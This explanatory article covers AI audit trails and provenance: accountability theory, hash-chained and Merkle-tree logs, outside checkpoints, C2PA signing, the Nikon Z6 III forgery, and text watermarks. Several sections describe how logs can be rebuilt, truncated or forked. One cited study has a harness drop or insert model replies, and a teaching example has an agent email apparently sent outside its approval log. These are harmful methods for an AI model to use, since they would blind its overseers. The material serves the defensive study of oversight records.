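# Audit trails and provenance for AI systems: what they let outsiders check, and why they do not certify safety

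## What does it mean to hold an AI system to account through its records?

An audit trail for an AI system is a time-ordered record of what people did to the system, what the system did, and who authorised it. Provenance is information about where an output, a dataset or a model came from and how it was produced. Companies that build or deploy AI systems increasingly have to keep such records or attach them to what they publish. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, but this requirement does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes Chinese rules under which providers must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

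People ask for an AI system's records because they want somebody to answer for what it does and because they want to know that it is safe. These two reasons are easy to confuse. It is fairly clear how records could help hold somebody responsible, but much less clear how they could establish safety, and a well-documented system can look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

### Actors and forums

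The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were subject to accountability, so he needed a definition that a body could fail to meet. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

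Some scholars held that reporting and debate were enough for accountability, without the possibility of consequences. Bovens disagreed, arguing that an actor with nothing to fear or hope for is merely handing over information. He preferred the term "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone and still gets people redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. A national audit office can expose waste, but parliament then has to put pressure on the minister. Many outsiders who examine AI systems are in the audit office's position. They can find a fault, but someone else has to act on it.

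Publishing information does not by itself meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply Bovens to algorithms likewise hold that accountability requires transparency and explainability, but that these are not enough.

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as examples of actors, and a court, a supervisor or an auditor as examples of forums, but it does not list the AI system as either. A model has no obligations and cannot pay a fine, so "holding an AI system to account" means holding to account the people who built it, bought it or run it.

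*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after an error, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. A forum can then ask the right question and get no useful answer, even from people who are being honest. This is the basic reason to keep records as events happen.

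### Evaluating, auditing, certifying

Three words for checking a system are often swapped for one another, though they commit the checker to quite different things.

"Evaluation" is the loosest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. An audit also needs requirements set beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and judging objectively how far it meets stated requirements. A researcher who feeds a loan model odd applications to see what it does is evaluating it, while one who first decides what would count as unequal treatment of men and women and then checks for it is auditing it.

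Independence matters too, though writers disagree about whether it belongs in the definition of an audit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, accepts that an internal unit with enough power and independence can do an audit of some value, but would call the same work "evaluation" or "assurance" if the product team did it.

Diakopoulos argues more broadly that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because forums still have to understand the findings and apply them. In Bovens's terms, an audit gives the forum better questions to ask and better grounds for judgement. Even an excellent audit has no consequences if no forum takes it up.

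Certification goes further than either. It is a formal statement by a responsible body that a system meets a defined standard within a stated scope. ISO/IEC uses the word only for statements by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what it certifies; a provider's own statement is a "declaration". This difference matters in practice in Europe. Verma and colleagues explain that a high-risk system must carry a CE mark and a signed declaration of conformity, but an independent "notified body" examines the system only in certain cases. A signed declaration, though not a certificate, gives a court or regulator somebody to pursue.

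Even a real certificate guarantees less than people often assume. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw it, and ISO/IEC notes that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the auditor's narrower job. A similar gap is likely with "certified" AI. A body can certify only against written requirements, so a certificate of safety requires a written account of what safe means for the AI system in question.

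The last term is "evaluable", which here describes a system that someone other than its maker can test, with a real chance of finding a fault if there is one. Verma and colleagues use a similar term, "auditability", for the capacity of a system for systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, and add that a system can have this capacity without being transparent or explainable. "Evaluable" is somewhat more demanding because it requires a real chance of finding a fault. If a bank lets outsiders test its model on ten applications that the bank chose, the model is technically open to testing but not evaluable to any useful degree.

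### What kinds of record there are

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides records into two kinds. Records *about* a system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and roughly concern what should happen. Records *from* a system describe how it actually ran. Splitting the second kind again is useful, because a log of a service over six months supports very different conclusions from the record of one decision. The three resulting kinds are development records (training data, test results, approvals), operating records (which version was live, who changed a setting, which alarms went off), and the record of a single output (this input, this version, this time, this result).

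In computer security, the older sense of "audit trail" mostly covered systems in operation. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is a record of who accessed a computer system and what they did there. Ojewale and colleagues extend the term to cover the whole life of a model and put human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, in the same sequence as technical events. They also want the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected.

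Provenance spans these categories because it follows a thing rather than a period of time. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which people can use to assess that thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Provenance therefore informs a judgement that somebody still has to make.

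### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in the United States applies to a bank for a loan of $8,000. A model scores her application at 571, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and the bank sends her a refusal letter.

The law entitles an applicant who is refused credit to some disclosure. A circular from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, quotes official commentary under which a lender must give specific reasons for the refusal, and listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score is not enough. But Regulation B, which governs these notices, does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A notice can therefore be accurate and lawful but give the applicant very little to act on.

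At least four different questions are open to her, or to someone acting for her.

The record of a single output is almost direct evidence of where that output came from. For a disputed score, it can show which version of the model produced the score, at what minute, and that the input included an address history from a credit bureau. That may be enough to expose a fault. Finding that the address history belongs to another person with the same name, for example, nearly settles the dispute.

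To find out what happened inside the organisation, she needs development and operating records that show who approved the model, on what test results, and who set the cut-off and when. Ojewale and colleagues work through a similar, invented case in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the underwriters later call unsuitable. A good audit trail would give investigators the version, settings and approvals in chronological order. They would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice, because a trail establishes the sequence of events but not their causes.

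A record of the order of events is still useful. Suppose the trail shows that someone raised a bank's cut-off score from 560 to 600 on Monday, and that the bank refused an applicant with a score of 571 on Tuesday. The order alone doesn't prove that the change caused the refusal, but anyone can compare the applicant's score with both cut-offs and see that it did. In a more complicated system, an outsider would need to rerun the old version on the same input, which is possible only if somebody kept both the version and the input. Records make a system easier to evaluate mainly by helping outsiders identify which test to run and providing the materials to run it.

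*Was the output right?* That depends on what "right" means. If it means the bank followed its own policy, the records and the policy together may show whether it did. If it means she would have failed to repay, the bank will probably never find out, since it did not lend to her. If it means the decision was fair, she needs a standard of fairness, and probably other people's applications to compare with hers. In each case the record supplies the inputs, but the standard for judging the output has to come from elsewhere, as do the correct facts where the bank may have them wrong, such as her actual income.

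*Is the system safe in general?* For a lending model, this might mean that it does not systematically turn away people who would repay, discriminate unlawfully, or become erratic when the economy changes. Most of the people this concerns have not applied yet. Her own record is a single case, and even a long run of clean records provides limited statistical evidence about other cases. Diakopoulos adds that some effects are hard to audit because they become visible only over an extended period. The system also changes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

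| Question | Development records | Operating records | Record of the single output | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did this output come from? | Some help: origin of the model and its data | Some help: version live at the time | Most of the answer | Grounds for trusting the record |
| What happened inside the organisation? | Much: tests, approvals, waivers | Much: changed settings, complaints | Little | Interviews and analysis, to learn why |
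| Was the output right? | Some help: the policy the model was meant to follow | Some help: comparable cases | Some help: the inputs and the result | A standard of rightness, and the applicant's true circumstances |
| Is the system safe in general? | Some help: past test results | Some help: past failures | Almost nothing | Tests on new cases, and a definition of "safe" |

The forums also differ from row to row. The applicant mostly wants to know whether the output was right, and a court or an ombudsman could take that up. General safety is more naturally a matter for a supervisor, who may have no particular interest in her. In Europe, that supervisor will eventually have more records to examine. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that AI systems for judging a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the logging duty will cover them once it applies.

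### The claim to test

Disclosure can make a system easier to evaluate without certifying that it is safe. It has to include confidential access for auditors as well as publication, since Brundage and colleagues argue that much of the relevant detail is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret.

The claim about evaluability could turn out to be false. It would be weakened if outsiders with access to records caught no more faults than outsiders working from outputs alone, if paperwork used up time that auditors would otherwise spend on tests, or if keeping records distorted their content. The last worry has some basis, since Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping that accountability rules had imposed on them. There is little direct evidence for the claim yet. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future work both studies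 of how auditors and regulators use trail data and field experiments on whether the availability of audits changes anyone's behaviour.

Records cannot themselves certify safety, because certification is a statement by a responsible body. A more useful question is whether such a body would have good grounds to certify a system from its records alone. A convincing example would be a system that a body had judged safe in general using only the records, where the judgement held up on new cases and for reasons found in the records. Records can be enough when the standard is narrow. If a bank must have a human review every refusal, for example, a complete and trustworthy log settles whether it did. A regulator could define safety as meeting that requirement, and the records would then be enough to certify it, though an applicant whose address history was wrong might disagree that the system was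 safe.

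## What does an AI audit trail contain, and how can an outsider tell whether it was altered?

An outsider can use a log to tell whether a bank reviewed every refused loan only if staff recorded every review and nobody has changed the entries since. Engineers have good tools for detecting later changes, but much weaker ones for making sure that every event is logged. When a log passes a cryptographic check, an outsider can easily mistake evidence that the entries are unchanged for evidence that the log is complete.

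### What goes into the trail

The design that Ojewale and colleagues propose follows a language model from the collection of its training data to its daily use. Software can record most of the technical events automatically, but a person has to enter the decisions. ("Fine-tuning" in the table means further training of an existing model on narrower data.)

| Stage | Technical events | Decisions beside them |
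|---|---|---|
| Building the base model | Data sources and licences, filtering, training settings, test results | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
| Choosing a base model | Name, version, supplier, licence | Who owns the project, intended and excluded uses |
| Adapting and testing it | Dataset version, fine-tuning run, prompts, evaluation results | Permission to use the data, sign-off for release and its conditions |
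| Deployment | Version live in each place, prompt templates, generation settings, safety filters | The go-live decision, limits on who may use the system |
| Operation | Usage, triggered filters, signs of drift, incidents | Who handled an incident, on what evidence, and what they decided |

The software records three kinds of decision. An approval authorises something, such as opening a version to more customers. A risk waiver lets a team depart from a standard control, within stated limits. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as that the training data was properly licensed. Each entry names the person responsible, gives a reason and points to supporting documents. Without these entries, a deployment approved by a committee and one pushed through by an engineer alone could look identical in the log.

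Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail system into layers for capture, storage and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters, placed inside developers' existing tools, send an event when, for example, a training run ends or somebody changes a prompt template. The storage layer appends each event to a single sequence, with a timestamp and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The use layer lets an auditor filter that sequence, check it for tampering, compare two releases, and export a portion as evidence.

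Much of the practical value comes from the shared identifiers, which let an auditor connect an approval in one department with a settings change in another. They also let a program check some rules automatically. For example, if an industry required an approval before every deployment, a short program could look for deployments that lacked one. When a bank buys its model from a supplier, the supplier can publish a signed reference to its own log entry, along with a few harmless fields, and keep the rest private.

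Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that implements part of this design. It records training through an add-on to a common training tool and prompts managers to enter their approvals at a command line. The library shows that the design is feasible, but no code can show whether busy managers would fill in the reasons honestly.

### A complaint about a mortgage

BankGPT, the mortgage assistant in Ojewale and colleagues' invented case, answers customers' questions, while human loan officers make the final decisions. The bank fine-tunes a supplier's model on old customer service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. It connects the assistant to its product catalogue for current rates and releases it to some customers. The complaint about the unsuitable mortgage arrives months later.

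With an audit trail, investigators could find every event around that date that carries the assistant's identifier. They could establish the version, settings and approvals, which data went into that version, how it scored at sign-off, and when the bank made it available to this group of customers.

Investigators could not tell from the trail why this customer got bad advice, and they might not even know what the advice was. The library's component for live traffic stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each request and reply, and optionally a short preview. The full text is left to separate internal logs with tighter access. If the bank kept no such logs, its investigators could show exactly which configuration had produced the advice but could not read the advice itself. They could use the hash to confirm a copy the customer had saved, if it matched to the last character, but nobody can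 feasibly recover a conversation from its hash.

### The hash chain

The same kind of fingerprint protects the order and content of the trail. SHA-256, the function in Ojewale and colleagues' library, turns data of any length into a 32-byte value. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Each entry's hash covers both the event and the hash before it:

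hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of event i. The first event has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" as h₀. Suppose BankGPT's trail has four events:

1. Version 3 passes its evaluation.
2. The risk committee approves version 3 for 500 pilot customers.
3. Engineers open version 3 to all customers.
4. A customer complains.

Event 3 went beyond what event 2 allowed. Someone later covers this up by changing "500 pilot customers" to "all customers" in event 2. An auditor who reruns the formula gets the stored value for h₁ but not for h₂, because the text of event 2 has changed. If the editor replaces h₂ too, the check fails at event 3, because h₃ was computed from the original h₂.

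A more thorough editor can repair the whole chain. SHA-256 is public and needs no password, so anyone who controls the store can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ so that the chain passes every check. A long chain doesn't offer much protection either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a measured time of about 48 microseconds per event for a chained log of an AI agent's actions. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute.

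Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Removing event 4 erases the complaint and leaves the first three entries as a valid chain. An auditor who replays a bare chain can detect this only by already knowing what the last hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much for a bare chain when they describe replaying it as a way to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

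Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the final event each time. It exposed none of ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different inquirers. If the chain were the only safeguard, a determined operator could also have hidden every edit and deletion by recomputing the later hashes. The simulated tampering evidently did not do this, since the chain exposed most of the changes.

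### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone the operator doesn't control. Suppose the bank sends h₄ to its regulator on Monday evening. Those 32 bytes reveal nothing readable about the bank's customers. If someone rewrites event 2 on Thursday and rebuilds the chain, the fourth hash will differ from the regulator's copy. If someone deletes event 4, the bank will have no fourth entry to show.

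How far outsiders can rely on a log depends partly on who holds the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator. The same applies to the authorisation system for AI agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026). It provides its latest hash on request so that operators can deposit it elsewhere. Without such a deposit, a privileged insider could rewrite the entire log table undetected.

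A digital signature requires a secret key, so an intruder who breaks into the store but lacks the key cannot forge new entries. But the operator has the key and can sign a rewritten log. Signatures become more useful against the operator once outsiders hold signed checkpoints. A regulator with two incompatible checkpoints, both signed by the bank, can prove to a third party that the bank presented two different versions of its log. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes a signed checkpoint as a commitment that makes misbehaviour undeniable.

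Early work on secure logs mostly aimed to protect them from intruders. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to prevent an attacker who captures a machine from reading earlier log entries or changing them unnoticed. This helps an honest bank after a break-in, but accountability also has to allow for a bank that wants to change its own records. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) treats whoever keeps the log as untrusted throughout. It also stresses that tampering is detected only if somebody checks. A regulator who files the weekly checkpoint but never asks to see the log therefore gains very little.

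Entries newer than the last checkpoint can still be altered, so an operator has to choose how often to send one. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. For an agent that takes one action per second, a checkpoint after every 100 actions leaves at most about 100 seconds of history open to rewriting. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. They consider write-once storage enough for internal audits, and suggest that two companies that already trust the same timestamping service or auditor may do better to use that. A blockchain is worth the trouble when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to keep the checkpoints.

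### Proving one entry in a million

Checking a single entry in a long chain takes a lot of work because the auditor has to follow the links from that entry to the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculate that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one randomly chosen event is present. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a tree and needed only 3 kilobytes.

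A Merkle tree starts with a hash of each event, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until a single hash remains. This hash, the root, serves as the checkpoint. With BankGPT's four events, the tree has a joint hash for events 1 and 2, another for events 3 and 4, and a root made from those two. To prove that event 2 is in the log, the bank shows the regulator event 2, the hash of event 1 and the joint hash of events 3 and 4. The regulator hashes event 2, joins that hash with the hash of event 1, and hashes the pair. The regulator then joins the result with the joint hash of events 3 and 4, hashes that pair, and compares the answer with the root on file.

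That proof took two hashes for four events. Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. It takes about 20 doublings to get from one entry to a million, so proving one entry in a log of that size takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The bank can therefore show a regulator one approval without handing over anyone else's complaint.

The best-known use of the method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the bank can find it in the logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies proofs that an entry is present and that a log has only grown. If BankGPT's trail grows from four events to eight, the new root is computed from the old root and one hash for events 5 to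 8, so that one hash is enough to prove that the first four events are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Even with these logs, a dishonest operator could show one history to the bank and another to the browser, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address this problem. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the checkpoints they have received, or that the operator publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same one.

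Certificate Transparency also gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate, because its designers intend browsers to refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log. An AI audit trail usually lacks this advantage, since an AI assistant's bad advice reaches the customer whether or not anybody logged it.

### Events that never reached the log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a distinction from financial auditing. Auditors check whether recorded transactions happened and, separately, whether every transaction was recorded. In a hypothetical teaching example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which handles every outgoing message, shows four such emails from the agent's account, so one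 is missing from the log.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, someone may have deleted its entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have sent it from the same account. An outside checkpoint could expose a rebuilt chain, but not an email that was never logged, because the chain would still match every checkpoint. Only the gateway's record revealed the discrepancy, and it is useful because neither the agent nor the team running the agent controls what goes into it.

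In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same point on working software. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and normally also write the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it keep false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

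Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. When a model driving SWE-agent, a widely used open-source coding agent, sends several tool requests at once, the program rejects the message and records neither it nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the logs still looked complete. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 that they had not altered, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

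Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they had kept a second ledger outside the harness, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing the harness's records with this ledger, under rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This is strong evidence that a second ledger helps detect alterations, though the runs lasted seven minutes at most, and the ledger is no help if a dishonest operator controls both it and the harness. The model's supplier partly met that objection in these runs by keeping its own copies of all 708 exchanges, every one of which matched the ledger. Few organisations are set up this way. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software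 that wrote it.

Incomplete records are more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. To refute "a person approves every external email", an auditor needs one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals with no matching entry. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no sound method can support such a claim if a violation could occur without changing any record outside the operator's control. If a needed record is missing, Zhao recommends that the auditor report the claim as undecidable and name the record that would have settled it. For example, if a storage migration destroyed an hour of the approvals log, the lack of an approval for an email from that hour would not show that nobody approved it.

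Authentic entries can also mislead. A click on "approve" shows that somebody using a certain account clicked, but Zhao notes that it does not show what the person understood. Similarly, if a member of BankGPT's risk committee wrote "evaluation reviewed" without opening the evaluation, the chain will preserve that false statement.

### Why the output itself has to be kept

The natural way to find out whether a new prompt template caused BankGPT's bad advice is to rerun the customer's question with the old template and the new one. But rerunning may not replace storing the original answers, even if the bank has kept the model, the prompt and the settings needed to regenerate them.

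With language models this often fails. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes that randomness, so the model always takes the token it scores highest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and still getting 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City".

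The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference that results can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

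Rerunning the prompt could badly mislead investigators in a dispute. If a complainant insists that the model said "New York City", an investigator who tries the prompt a few times will almost certainly see "Queens, New York" and may wrongly conclude that the complainant misremembers. The problem probably grows with output length, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier research in which longer outputs varied more between runs.

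Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent. Its method also works when the temperature is above zero, provided that the operator fixes the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. It seems that operators can get exact replay if they accept slower processing, which may be worthwhile for high-stakes uses.

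A replay still requires the same model and the same inputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind an old name, in which case the investigator is testing a different model. BankGPT also looks up current mortgage rates, which will have changed months after the complaint, so a replay will be faithful only if the bank stored what the assistant originally retrieved.

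An operator that may have to answer for an output should therefore store it. Reruns are still useful for learning how a version tends to behave. If investigators put the customer's question to the old version 1,000 times and it recommends the unsuitable mortgage 300 times, that is an important finding about the version, regardless of what it told this customer.

### What the records cost

Cryptographic protection adds little storage or delay. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on simulated agent actions, a plain log took 272 bytes per event and a fully protected one took 512, so a million protected events would fill about half a gigabyte. The 48 microseconds per event is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to reply. Having a second writer keep an outside ledger takes more storage. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to hold slightly more data than the records it checked,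 and as actually stored it took up 2.78 times their size. For a busy service, people's attention is probably scarcer than storage or computing time. Ojewale and colleagues expect millions of entries, so readers will need software to pick out the ones that matter.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the full conversations that make a log useful in a dispute are also what customers would least like a bank to keep. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete them even when the log is append-only. The system encrypts the private content and builds the chain from hashes and decisions, so an operator can later erase the content without breaking the chain. The erasure is itself logged, so an outsider can see that the content once existed and when the operator removed it. But investigators may still need what was erased. BankGPT's complaint surfaced months after the release, so if the bank erased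 conversations after 30 days, its investigators would have an intact chain but could not read the conversation. Hashes can also reveal some content, since anyone who can guess a short message can hash the guess and check for a match.

Bindschaedler and colleagues limit disclosure by encrypting each event under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those events. This limit depends on the audit being cooperative, because a court that compels the operator to surrender the master key for a batch can read every event in that batch.

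Audit trails can also expose employees to surveillance. Another of Ojewale and colleagues' hypothetical cases concerns NoteAssist, which drafts doctors' notes after a visit. When follow-up care goes missing, the hospital wants to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. This is a sensible safety question, but the log needed to answer it also shows how carefully each doctor works. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users. They recommend favouring descriptive data over raw text and recording who consults the logs. A doctor could then find out that a manager had read them, but only afterwards.

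## What does provenance information attached to an AI output prove?

Provenance information travels with an AI output, so outsiders may be able to check it even when the audit trail stays with the company, as it usually does. Provenance information takes four main forms: signed metadata in media files, watermarks, source citations in generated text, and records or proofs of which model gave an answer. In each case, a successful check proves something fairly narrow. People can easily conclude too much from it, for instance by wrongly assuming that a photograph with a valid signature must show a real event.

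### Signed metadata in media files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that lets cameras, editing programs and AI image generators attach a signed record to the files they produce. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would offer news organisations a C2PA system for two of its cameras.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera. The camera writes a record called the manifest, which on Nikon's cameras can include the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. (An AI image generator would instead record that a model made the picture, and an editing program can add the changes it made.) The camera also adds a hash of the image, which ties the manifest to that one picture. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder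 of the key.

A newspaper's picture editor can then run the file through checking software. The software recomputes the hash, which won't match if anyone has changed a single pixel. It also checks the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the manifest, for example by changing the date. Lastly, it looks for the certificate authority on a list of approved authorities, which C2PA maintains and all checking software must recognise. Without this trust list, a forger could set up a certificate authority, issue a certificate in Canon's name and sign anything with it.

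If the file passes, a device or program with an approved certificate signed exactly this picture and these statements, and nobody has changed either since. The editor still does not know whether the statements were true. The camera's clock may have been wrong, or the photographer may have pointed the camera at a good print of somebody else's picture. A genuine photograph of a flooded street can also have a caption that names the wrong town.

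### A forged picture from the Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update. The service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days after the release, Nikon confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the attack exploited the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture. Horshack first used the mode to obtain a valid signature for an image from a camera that had no certificate. He then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, and grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6 III that had no C2PA signing. His C2PA camera used this file in a multiple exposure and signed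 the result, which verification software accepted as authentic.

The hash and the signature both worked correctly, but the camera would sign image data that had not come from its own sensor. Checking the signature could not have exposed this fault. Horshack found it by experimenting with two cameras, without access to Nikon's records. Outsiders could therefore evaluate the camera, at least if they had his skills.

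Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, but owners who already had one could keep signing pictures as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's online service. Checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but did not do so by default, so the forged pictures failed only when Horshack switched the lookup on. Heise's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites also kept accepting them. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the lookup automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

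The revocation also affected honest photographers. C2PA lets an issuer limit a revocation to signatures made after a certain time, so that older ones remain valid if, for example, someone steals a key. This would not have helped Nikon's first customers, because the flaw had presumably been there since the launch, leaving no earlier signatures to preserve. Nikon told them that the credentials on their images could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so even a photographer with a genuine flood picture could not use its signature as evidence.

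### Labels that disappear on the way

A missing manifest means very little. Most cameras do not write one, and a screenshot of a signed picture does not keep the picture's manifest. Websites often discard metadata when they process an upload.

The Washington Post tested this in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Its journalists took a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attaches C2PA metadata, and posted it on eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The Post tested only one video, but in a larger test in 2025, the publication Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos about 500 times across five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of the posts.

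These failures could do more harm as labels become familiar, because viewers who are used to seeing a label on AI-generated videos may assume an unlabelled video is real.

### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small changes to an image's pixels that viewers do not notice but a detector can find. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images, and that Anthropic has built the text watermark for its Claude models on the text version, SynthID-Text.

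A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words, which is normally partly random. Often several words would do equally well, such as "strong" and "solid". A secret key, combined with the preceding text, determines which candidates count as matches, and the system favors those when it picks. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament among them, using scores computed from the key to decide each round. The detector uses the same key to test whether the text has more matches than chance would produce.

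Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph that has eight swappable words. Seven of them match the key in the watermarked version, and four match in an ordinary version. Somebody must then decide how many matches count as a watermark. If each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching, nine of the 256 equally likely patterns of matches and misses contain at least seven matches, so a threshold of seven would wrongly flag 3.5 per cent of ordinary paragraphs. The table extends the calculation to other cases, assuming that a swappable word in watermarked text matches seven times out of eight and that the words are independent. Real systems will have different figures.

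| Text | Flagged at | Ordinary texts wrongly flagged | Marked texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 swappable words | 7 matches | 3.5% | 26% |
| 8 swappable words | 8 matches | 0.4% | 66% |
| 80 swappable words | 60 matches | 0.0004% | 0.07% |
| 80 swappable words, half of them later replaced by a person | 60 matches | 0.0004% | 88% |

For short texts, a stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses most of the marked texts. At the looser threshold, a university that checked 10,000 human-written paragraphs would wrongly flag about 350. Both kinds of error become rare with longer texts. If someone rewrites the marked texts, the detector misses most of them, though false accusations remain rare.

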